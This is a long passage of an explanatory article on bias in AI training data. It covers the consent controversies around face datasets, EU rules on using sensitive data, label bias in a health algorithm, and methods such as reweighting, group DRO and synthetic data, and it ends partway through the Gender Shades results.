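Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face or checking whether two photographs show the same person. The models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But individual models differed. Among the groups large enough to compare, one face detector was least accurate for a group of men of African ancestry, and another for a group of men of European ancestry.

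The detailed labels helped explain some of the gaps. One face detector did worse on men partly because it was less accurate on bald heads. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Models that compare two faces were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more. For this last gap, Xiang and colleagues suggest making the model less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more images of women.

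They also found skewed associations in more general models. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, gave a gender-neutral description to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, sometimes replied "drug dealer" or "prostitute" when asked a person's occupation, and these answers followed stereotypes about gender and ancestry.

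### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM used a much cheaper method in January 2019, when it released nearly a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr to help researchers study bias in face recognition. It labelled the faces using ten ways of describing and measuring them. The accompanying paper, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), acknowledges that Flickr's users are a skewed group, so the collection was not a representative sample of the world's faces either.

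The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a picture without paying. But a photographer's licence does not mean that the people in the picture have consented. IBM did not have express consent from the photographers or their subjects, according to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr photos were scraped to train facial recognition software* (2019). Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reports that IBM defended the project as research to make face recognition more accurate. Many photographers said they had never imagined such a use.

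Getting out of the dataset was difficult. IBM sent it only to research teams, so people had no direct way to learn that they were in it. CBS News reported that NBC News had built a tool for searching the dataset by Flickr username. The tool helped photographers more than the people they had photographed. Robitzki reported in Futurism that one photographer with over 1,000 pictures in the dataset got IBM to delete four.

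Illinois's unusually strict Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, and to publish a schedule for how long they will keep it. In 2020 Illinois residents sued IBM and four companies that had allegedly obtained the dataset: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst. A judge let most of the claims against IBM go ahead, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*.

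None of the cases ended with a ruling that the dataset was illegal. The parties agreed to end the IBM and FaceFirst cases, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Microsoft and Amazon won theirs in October 2022 because their handling of the data had too little connection to Illinois. Both had downloaded the dataset to evaluate it and then decided not to use it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). Google won a dismissal in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint and Google settled in 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. IBM also seems to have stopped distributing the dataset. People looking for a copy reported that its official page was gone,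 in comments reproduced in Lightrun's *Data request IBM Diversity in Faces dataset DiF*.

### Google's face scans

Google paid people for face scans, but workers on the project said they had misled participants about what they were agreeing to. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors had offered $5 gift cards for the scans, which Google wanted for its Pixel 4 phone. Managers gave the contractors daily quotas and told them to prioritise people with dark skin, according to Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019). The managers also reportedly encouraged contractors to call the scan a "selfie game". Some students who took part later said they didn't remember hearing Google's name.

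In the most serious allegation, a former contractor said workers were told to approach homeless people because they were "the least likely to say anything to the media", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019). Randstad, a staffing firm, employed the contractors, and accounts differ on how much Google knew. DiversityInc reports that one source told the Daily News no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the advice about Black homeless people.

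Google told Vice that one of its two goals for the face scans was to make the phone's face unlock work fairly (*Google is investigating why it trained facial recognition on dark-skinned homeless people*). It opened an investigation and stopped the scans. Atlanta's city attorney demanded an explanation, according to Android Central's *Google ends facial scanning program that was targeting homeless people*. In an internal email, Google executives called the reports "very disturbing". The company does not appear to have published its findings.

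Google was trying to fix a real shortage, since face software has often worked worse on dark skin. But daily quotas gave its contractors a reason to hurry people and hide the purpose of the scans. Sony's vendors also had targets, but Sony set them for the collection as a whole and rejected thousands of photographs with faulty forms. Its vendors therefore had less to gain from being careless about consent.

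### Whether inclusion is good for the people included

All three companies presented their projects as a way to make AI fairer, but some critics doubt that inclusion helps in the case of face recognition. Woody Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science quoted in Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, said that the technology can do great harm when it makes mistakes but becomes more oppressive as it gets more accurate. For a minority that the police already watch closely, a more accurate system might lead to fewer mistaken arrests, but it would also make people easier to identify at a protest or a place of worship. On this view, people in that minority are better off if developers have few pictures of them. Xiang and colleagues raise a related concern, that collecting still more data from some marginalised groups can worsen their "hypervisibility".

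One reply is that people who stay out of the training data can still have the finished model used on them. Police can run a face recognition system on people who were scarce in its training data, and those people may then face more false matches. Exclusion also causes harm unrelated to surveillance. The skin-cancer classifier DeepDerm worked much worse on dark skin until researchers retrained it on a balanced set of photographs. Phones that don't recognise their owners and dictation software that can't transcribe an accent accurately cause smaller problems, but people face them every day.

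Much of this disagreement comes from thinking about different uses. A skin-cancer classifier is of little use for tracking people, so the case for inclusion is strong as long as patients agree and their records are secure. Face recognition is harder to judge, because pictures that help a phone recognise its owner can also help a camera recognise a stranger. Inclusion is worthwhile there only if someone can hold developers to the use they promised. Sony forbids using FHIBE to evaluate law enforcement tools, but its terms bind only the people who accept them, and copied photographs are hard to get back.

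Individual consent doesn't fully solve this problem, because the risks and benefits affect a whole group. If a thousand members give their photographs and one refuses, the resulting model will probably work better on the person who refused too. This is an argument for letting the group decide together.

### Collections run by the community

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of the Māori language to record themselves, used the recordings to build speech recognition, and kept control of the data. Its licence is meant to ensure that any use benefits Māori people. A community organisation may also earn people's trust more easily than an outside company, and its members can tell whether a recording or label is right.

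This approach requires money, technical staff and an organisation that members accept as speaking for them. Many groups in a developer's tables, such as women over 60 with dark skin, have no such organisation. Members may also disagree about which uses of their data are acceptable.

Partnerships with companies can supply money and skills, but the community may have less control. In *Working To Solve AI's Disability Bias*, Bowler (2026) describes an initiative by Ottobock (a maker of artificial limbs), Microsoft and Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) to work with disabled people on how AI images portray disability. In any such project, it matters who owns the data and who can refuse new uses of it. For example, Sony's participants can withdraw their own pictures but have no vote on the terms for other people's.

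### The legal bind in the European Union

European developers face two sets of rules with competing demands. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and medicine. It requires developers to use training and test data that are "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, and to check the data for bias. The Act sets no minimum representation ratio, so developers have to choose and defend a standard.

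To check for bias, a developer often needs to know people's ethnicity or health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, classes both as "special categories" of data, along with religion, sexual orientation and some others. It forbids organisations to record or use such data except on certain grounds, such as explicit consent. Age and sex are not special categories, so a European company can count the women over 60 in its data much more easily than it can count Roma or disabled people.

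The original AI Act included a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed widening it in November 2025, and the EU adopted an amended version on 8 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July. A new Article 4a replaces the old exception and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems or that develop or use other AI systems and models. These additional organisations may use the exception only for bias that is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not oblige them to look for such bias.

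Everyone who relies on Article 4a must show that using the sensitive data is "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed a looser test, "necessary", which the Council and Parliament tightened, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had also asked for the stricter test, as the National Law Review reports. The organisation must meet these conditions:

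- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- It protects the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and limits their reuse.
- It controls and records who has access.
- It does not pass the data to anyone else or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

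These conditions suit a private check inside one company. They would not allow a company to publish a dataset like FHIBE, which includes people's ancestry, so a project like that still needs another legal ground, such as the consent Sony obtained. The deletion rule could also make repeated testing harder, because a company that corrects a bias, deletes the data and retrains its model a year later may have to collect the same information again. Even with permission to use sensitive data, a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity would still have to ask its patients for it, and they could refuse.

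Article 4a already applies in December 2026, but the duties in Article 10 do not. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Developers can therefore use sensitive data to look for bias more than a year before Article 10 requires any of them to look for it. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process at the start of July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

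## Why a balanced dataset can still be biased

Alloula and colleagues found that, in some tasks, adding records until every group has equal numbers makes little difference to accuracy. Even where it helps, the labels may still measure the wrong thing, an unfair process may have produced the records, and other details in the data may differ between the groups.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

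Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places in these programmes are scarce, so the health systems use software to score patients by expected need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product of this kind, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

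At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

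As a simplified example, suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and a care programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. If the predictions are accurate, White patients qualify with four illnesses and Black patients with five. Training on a million patients from each group would give the same result. The gap can remain even if race is left out of the data, because past bills can show who gets less care.

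To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are impossible to know in advance, so 46.5% is not the share that a better label would produce.

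In a separate experiment, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of records and changed only the label, which is what the models had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second label was less useful for anyone trying to control spending, because the patients in its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

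Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Within each band of scores, picking patients at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those predicted to have the most illnesses would have made it 26.9%.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports a reduction of 84%.

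A developer could not have found this fault by testing the predictions against the label, because the software passed that test. The developer needs a second measure of whatever the label stands for, such as diagnoses or blood pressure, and should compare it between groups at the same score. If H is health and R is the score, the check is whether

average H for Black patients with score R = average H for White patients with score R

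KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a June 2026 podcast interview with Obermeyer, discusses health care's progress since the study. Medical AI in general is still rarely checked against patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could find registered prospective trials for only 34 of the devices that US regulators had cleared by December 2025. Only three had trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

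### When the records repeat a skewed process

Suresh and Guttag imagine a developer who adds more women's résumés to the training data of a résumé-rating model. The model does not improve, because the assessors' ratings it learns from are biased against women. In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) found that adding people from a scarce group can widen the gap between groups. They used three standard datasets: Adult (incomes from the US census), COMPAS (whether US defendants reoffended) and the Dutch census.

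In one experiment on the Dutch data, the training set contained 100 men while the number of women increased from 2 to 100, with 50 random samples at each size. The gap between women and men grew on every measure used except AUC (also called AUROC). It also grew when the number of women stayed at 100 and men were added. But the gap shrank when only women with the favourable outcome were added.

Suppose 60% of the men in a set of loan records were approved, but only 20% of the women. A training set with ten women would contain about two approvals for women, too few for the model to learn much about how women differ from men. Adding ten more women at random would bring the count to about 4 out of 20, and further random additions would make the lower rate clearer. If the ten added women had all been approved, the count would instead be 12 out of 20, or 60%, the same rate as for men. Adding still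 more approved women would push the women's rate above the men's.

Zhioua and colleagues found that models relied more on sex as the numbers of women and men became more equal. This can't fully explain why the gap widened, because reliance on sex also rose when the researchers added only women with favourable outcomes, and in that case the gap shrank. The gap depends on both how much the model uses sex and what it learns about it.

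The result shows only that a gap can grow. The experiment's training sets had at most 200 people, and all three datasets were tables, not pictures or text. When Chen and colleagues trained models on thousands of people from the same American income records, one gap between women and men shrank as the training set grew. Zhioua and colleagues also limit their advice to decisions in which group membership should not matter, such as loans and college admissions. They expect more examples of a scarce group to help with face recognition or detecting rare diseases.

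Balancing by outcome also changes the outcome rates in the data, so they may no longer match those in the real world. If biased loan officers caused a difference in approval rates between groups, there is a good case for removing it. But if a disease really is more common in one group, equalising its rate in the training data could make the model overestimate the risk for the other group.

A developer can check for biased labels before training by comparing the share of favourable labels in each group. If the shares differ, the next step is to find out who or what decided the labels. Training on progressively larger samples also helps, because a gap between groups that widens as the sample grows is unlikely to come from a shortage of examples.

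### When the rest of the picture carries the signal

Even when a dataset has accurate labels and equal numbers of pictures of women and men, the two sets of pictures can differ in ways that nobody has labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu, a collection with labels for activities. They removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and with men.

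They then trained a second model to predict the gender of the person in a picture from the picture's labels alone. On imSitu, balancing reduced its accuracy from 68% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But the first model's predictions still revealed gender. When the second model used those predictions instead of the true labels, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% before balancing.

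Wang and colleagues measured amplification by comparing how accurately a second model could predict gender from the first model's predictions and from the dataset's labels. They first added random mistakes to the labels until these were as inaccurate as the predictions. On imSitu, the second model was more accurate with the predictions by 20.5 percentage points before balancing and 21.6 after. On COCO, the gap was 9.9 points before and 10.4 after. Balancing did not reduce the gap, though some of it may come from the method, because the second model received graded scores from the first model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset.

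The researchers think the cause is things in the pictures that the dataset doesn't label. Suppose children are unlabeled but often appear in pictures of cooking, so a model learns to answer "cooking" for half of all pictures that show a child. If children appear in 30% of the non-cooking pictures of women and 10% of those of men, the model will wrongly label 15% of these pictures of women and 5% of those of men as cooking. This would happen even if the training set had equal numbers of male and female cooks.

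In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), Meister, Zhao and colleagues looked for such cues by hiding parts of each picture and training a classifier to predict the person's labelled gender from the rest. The table gives the classifier's AUC on COCO as a percentage, where 50 is no better than chance.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| A list of the labelled objects in the picture | 75.4 |
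| The person's outline | 74.8 |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| A box showing the person's size and position | 58.0 |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0 |

A picture's average colour, given as three numbers, was enough to predict better than chance whether it showed a woman or a man, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields. Women were more often close to the camera, and took up 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for men. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair dryers with women. The tests that hid parts of the picture gave similar results when the researchers repeated them with equal numbers of women and men.

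One response is to remove the cues, which Wang and colleagues did by penalising a model during training if another model could predict gender from its internal representations. This reduced amplification by more than half on both collections, with a small loss of accuracy. In a version of the method that blanks out parts of the picture, Meister and colleagues found that 76.8% of the removed pixels were in the background. On average, the method removed a fifth of the background, which may contain the objects the model is supposed to recognise.

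Meister and colleagues conclude that removing all gender cues from such datasets is largely infeasible. They don't assume that every cue does harm, and they advise developers to decide which are acceptable for each use. A model that recognises frisbees may reasonably rely on grass in the image, but one that describes people's jobs should not treat a handbag as evidence that someone is a nurse.

A developer can run the same kind of test by hiding the people and trying to predict their group from what remains. A high score shows that the cues exist, but not that the finished model uses them. To find out, the developer can check whether the model makes more mistakes on unusual combinations, such as women on sports fields.

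### Searching medical data for shortcuts

Similar cues in medical data can lead a model to rely on something that happens to go with the diagnosis instead of on signs of the disease. If one hospital supplied most of the cancer photographs, for example, a model could learn to associate that hospital's camera with cancer. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, said that "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction".

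Unberath and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, a tool to find possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in July 2026. An earlier version, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly invisible marks in medical images in tests that used hundreds of trained models.

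*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute, such as age or the year of a photograph, on two scales. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the label completely). Detectability measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or record itself. An attribute has to score high on both to be a likely shortcut, because a diagnostic model normally receives the image without the attributes and can only use those it can detect.

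To measure detectability, the tool divides the data into parts, trains a model to predict the attribute using all but one part, and tests it on the remaining part. It repeats this until every record has a prediction. If the disease affects the image, the tool trains separate models for malignant and benign cases. Otherwise a model might predict a patient's age from the cancer, which would not be a shortcut.

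The researchers tried the tool on a standard collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most likely shortcuts were the image's year and original size, which probably reveal the camera or clinic. Both remained detectable after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. Balancing the collection by sex or skin colour would not necessarily remove these shortcuts.

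To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to images and controlled how closely it matched the diagnosis. They trained a classifier on these images, then tested it on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark was as informative about the diagnosis as the year or image size, AUC was about 0.2 lower than when the mark kept its usual link with the diagnosis. This is a worst case, since the pattern is unlikely to be reversed in every image from a real clinic.

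The tool also gave useful results on other kinds of data. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. In doctors' notes about patients, the medical specialty was more informative than race or sex about whether the language was stigmatising, for two of the three kinds of language tested.

An expert still has to interpret the scores, because a genuine symptom would also score high on both scales. The tool can only examine attributes that someone has recorded, and its scores can't be compared between datasets. It also doesn't detect a shortage of examples. The utility of 0.000 for skin colour means that skin colour revealed almost nothing about which lesions in the collection were malignant, but the collection could still have too few examples of dark skin for a classifier to work well on dark skin.

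### In what sense a dataset can be free of bias

When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a dataset can either match the real rates or show equal rates for the two groups, so it cannot be unbiased by both standards.

A developer also can't balance everything that might act as a cue. COCO's 80 object labels allow 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about a million billion billion, so no collection could include equal numbers of women and men for each one. Even balancing the objects one at a time left Wang and colleagues with only 6,156 of their 22,826 training pictures. Features without labels are harder still to balance, because nobody has counted them. Some will differ between groups by chance. If a developer tested 1,000 features with no real connection to gender at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 would appear to be connected.

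A dataset can still be free of a particular fault, within a stated margin, and some datasets are much better than others. In Obermeyer's experiment, changing the label nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group. Whether a dataset is good enough depends on its use. The original cost records might be good enough for an insurer forecasting its spending, since patients of both races with the same score had similar costs, but they were not good enough for deciding who was sickest.

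The clinic with the skin-lesion photographs might make a claim that others could check: "These photographs are good enough to train a classifier that helps our dermatologists decide which lesions to biopsy. The labels come from biopsies. On new patients at our clinic, the classifier's detection rates for cancers on darker and lighter skin differ by no more than five percentage points." The clinic would have to defend the five-point limit, and test again if it bought new cameras or shared the model with another hospital. The claim would not cover screening the general public, because the labels cover only lesions that a doctor already found suspicious.

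## Training on the data you have, and testing the result group by group

The clinic wants its classifier to detect cancers on darker and lighter skin at rates that differ by no more than five percentage points. Suppose it has 9,500 photographs of lighter skin and 500 of darker skin, and can't get any more. It can still change how training uses those photographs, or add artificial ones. It then needs a test that can show whether the gap is within five points.

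### Reweighting and resampling

In ordinary training, 95% of the terms in the average penalty come from lighter-skinned patients. Reweighting multiplies the penalty for each photograph of darker skin by 19, so that both groups count equally. Oversampling has nearly the same effect, because it runs those photographs through the model 19 times as often. Undersampling drops 9,000 photographs of lighter skin and trains on 500 from each group.

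*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on four tasks in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. One task was to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by treating "man" as evidence against blond hair. The other tasks were to classify birds shown against land or water, judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and detect toxic comments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the group that did worst, where a group is a combination of clue and answer, such as blond men.

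| Training method | Hair | Birds | Sentences | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Undersampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO (explained below) | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Undersampling did this after cutting all four hair groups to 1,387 photographs each, which left 5,548, about 3% of the original set. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too easy or that reweighting made poor use of the extra data. On a harder task, throwing away 97% of the examples could do much more damage.

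Reweighting fails when a model memorises its training examples, because once a large network gets every example right, there is almost no penalty left to multiply. When Idrissi and colleagues removed the usual safeguards against memorising, such as stopping training early, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting but only 1.5 points with undersampling.

Improving accuracy for the worst-performing group usually lowers it somewhat for other groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on the hair task from 47.8% to 83.3% but lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. On the sentences, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8% and average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2%. Idrissi's team found a small gain on the same sentences, so the outcome seems to depend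 on the training settings.

Group labels are most valuable for choosing between versions of a model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose versions by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 10 to 24 percentage points lower, depending on the method. A clinic that can record skin tone for only some of its photographs should start with the ones it uses to choose between versions.

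### Why repeating examples does not add variety

Counting each of 100 people 100 times puts 10,000 entries in the average, but the data still comes from only 100 people. Suppose one darker-skinned patient in 200 has a cancer that looks unlike the others. A sample of 10,000 darker-skinned patients would include about 50 with that cancer, while a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of including none. If the smaller sample includes one, the model trains on 100 copies of the same lesion under the same lamp, and may learn to associate the lighting with cancer instead of learning what the lesion looks like.

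The same is true of simpler estimates. If the haemoglobin records of 100 women each appear 100 times, the average and its standard error do not change. The number of examples in the earlier formula for a group's error must therefore be the number of different people.

Weights also make the whole dataset less informative than its size suggests. Survey statisticians measure this by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. For the clinic, that is

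19,000² / (9,500 × 1² + 500 × 19²) = 1,900

An average that counts both groups equally would be no more precise than one from 1,900 photographs split evenly between them.

Sagawa and colleagues measured the consequence on the bird photographs. The smallest group, water birds on land, had 56 training examples. One model was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on new pictures from that group than on the group's training pictures. In the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point.

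### Training against the worst-off group's error

Reweighting fixes each group's weight in advance, even if a small group turns out to be easy. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to how badly each group is doing. It looks for the parameters θ that achieve

minimum over θ of [ maximum over groups g of L_g(θ) ]

where L_g(θ) is the average penalty in group g. The sum over groups in ordinary training is gone, and only the group with the largest penalty matters.

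The algorithm starts by giving every group equal weight. After each batch of examples, it multiplies each group's weight by e raised to the power (step size × that group's penalty) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then uses these weights to adjust the parameters. If two groups have penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 and the step size is 0.5, their weights move from 0.50 each to 0.40 and 0.60. The weights keep shifting toward the second group until its penalty falls to the first group's level or stops falling.

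At first, group DRO did not help the blond men. With standard settings, Sagawa's networks memorised the training photographs, so every group's penalty was close to zero and group DRO had no worst group to favour. Accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. When the researchers stopped training early, before the networks could memorise all the photographs, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3% with group DRO and fell to 25.0% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 91.8% with group DRO and 94.6% with ordinary training.

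Sagawa's team also added a term C/√n_g to each group's penalty, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group, because small groups lose more accuracy on new examples. With C = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, of 3,498 pictures. In the main comparison on birds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too large improved results for the small groups but made them worse for the large ones.

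Group DRO's advantage looks smaller in the later study. Idrissi's team tried 50 combinations of settings for every method. Ordinary training reached 79.7% on the hair task, far above the 47.8% in Sagawa's best comparison, so careful tuning may account for much of what researchers first credited to group DRO. The method also needs a group label for every training example, and it can focus on errors that no training can remove. For example, if one group's labels are partly wrong, that group's error stays high, and the algorithm keeps giving it more weight and the other groups less.

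### Fine-tuning on a small balanced set

The clinic could also train on all 10,000 photographs and then continue briefly on 500 from each group, adjusting the parameters in smaller steps. The model would keep most of what it had learned from the large set, and the last adjustments would come from balanced data. This kind of further training improved DeepDerm's performance on both skin tones, as described at the start.

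How much accuracy the larger group loses depends on how sensitive the task is to the way training data is divided between groups. Alloula and colleagues fitted straight lines to their results on skin images. Based on those lines, a group whose share of the fine-tuning data falls from 95% to 50% would lose about six points of accuracy if the groups are different image sources, and less than three if the groups are split by sex.

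Fine-tuning can fail because a large network quickly memorises 1,000 photographs. Adjusting only the last layer makes this less likely, but the mix of groups in the training data then has much less effect, as happened with the same skin images.

### Synthetic examples

The older way to make synthetic examples, SMOTE, works on tables of numbers. It picks a real record from the scarce group, finds a similar one and creates a new record between them. From the records of patients aged 60 and 70, it might create a record for a patient aged 64. The newer way is to train an image generator and use it to make pictures of the scarce group.

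*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested the first kind in simulations with two groups. Group A had 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples, and group B had 1,000 and 3,000. The gap is the difference between the groups in the share of positive examples that the model detected.

| Training data | Gap (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
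| Original | 28.0 | 61.9 |
| Reweighted to balance | 23.6 | 73.5 |
| SMOTE, all four sets made equal | 21.4 | 75.6 |
| SMOTE, adaptive amounts | 14.5 | 75.3 |

The adaptive method tries adding different amounts to each of the four sets and checks the results on real examples to find the smallest gap that doesn't reduce accuracy too much. Its success suggests that equal numbers are a convenient target but not the best one. When the researchers used records of US defendants and set separate cut-offs for women and men to limit the gap, fully balanced data sometimes gave worse predictions than the original data. When group B became very scarce in the simulations, the results with synthetic data became unstable because there were few real records to interpolate between.

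Image generators can do more, because they have learned from pictures outside the clinic's own collection. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to generate 40,000 chest scans, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age band and diagnosis (COVID-19 or normal). They scored classifiers in ten groups defined by sex and age, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

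A classifier trained on 58,499 real images scored 0.17 in its worst group. One trained first on the synthetic images and then on only 585 real ones scored 0.52. The order mattered, since the worst group scored only 0.16 when the researchers mixed the synthetic images with 500 real ones and trained on everything at once. They describe the mixing as harmful, but they trained no classifier on 500 real images alone, so it is unclear how much the synthetic images lowered the score, if at all.

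There are stronger reasons for caution. The generator had learned from 62,829 real images, so the whole process used far more than 585 real images. The test images for this comparison also appear to come from the generator's training set, which could have made its synthetic images unusually good training data for this test. A separate classifier recognised the requested age band in only about 35% of the synthetic images, where guessing would give 20%, so the set may have been much less balanced than the researchers had requested.

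Other results are mixed. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training first on synthetic X-rays improved accuracy in every demographic group. But on new images from the main dataset, the gap between the best and worst groups hardly changed. The gap in missed diagnoses narrowed. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025), generators fine-tuned on each group's pictures brought worst-group accuracy to about the level of group DRO. But on a set of face photographs, the plain generator worked better than any of the fine-tuned ones.

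*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) points out that synthetic data relies on a generator that works equally well for every group, but the groups that need synthetic data are the ones least represented in the generator's training data. A generator trained on 500 photographs of dark skin may produce 9,000 variations on those 500 patients. It may also add stereotypes from its earlier training.

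Synthetic patient records also don't automatically protect real patients' privacy. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a synthetic dataset gives accurate answers to enough questions about the original data, an attacker can use those answers to reconstruct people's records.

### Gender Shades and the tests that followed

None of these remedies is much use unless the model is tested on each group separately. *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), made such tests standard. It examined commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that classified faces as female or male. About 80% to 86% of the faces in the usual test collections were lighter-skinned, so a program could fail on darker-skinned faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from official portraits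 of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by skin type and gender.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), for which Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018.

| | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, repeat test |
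|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
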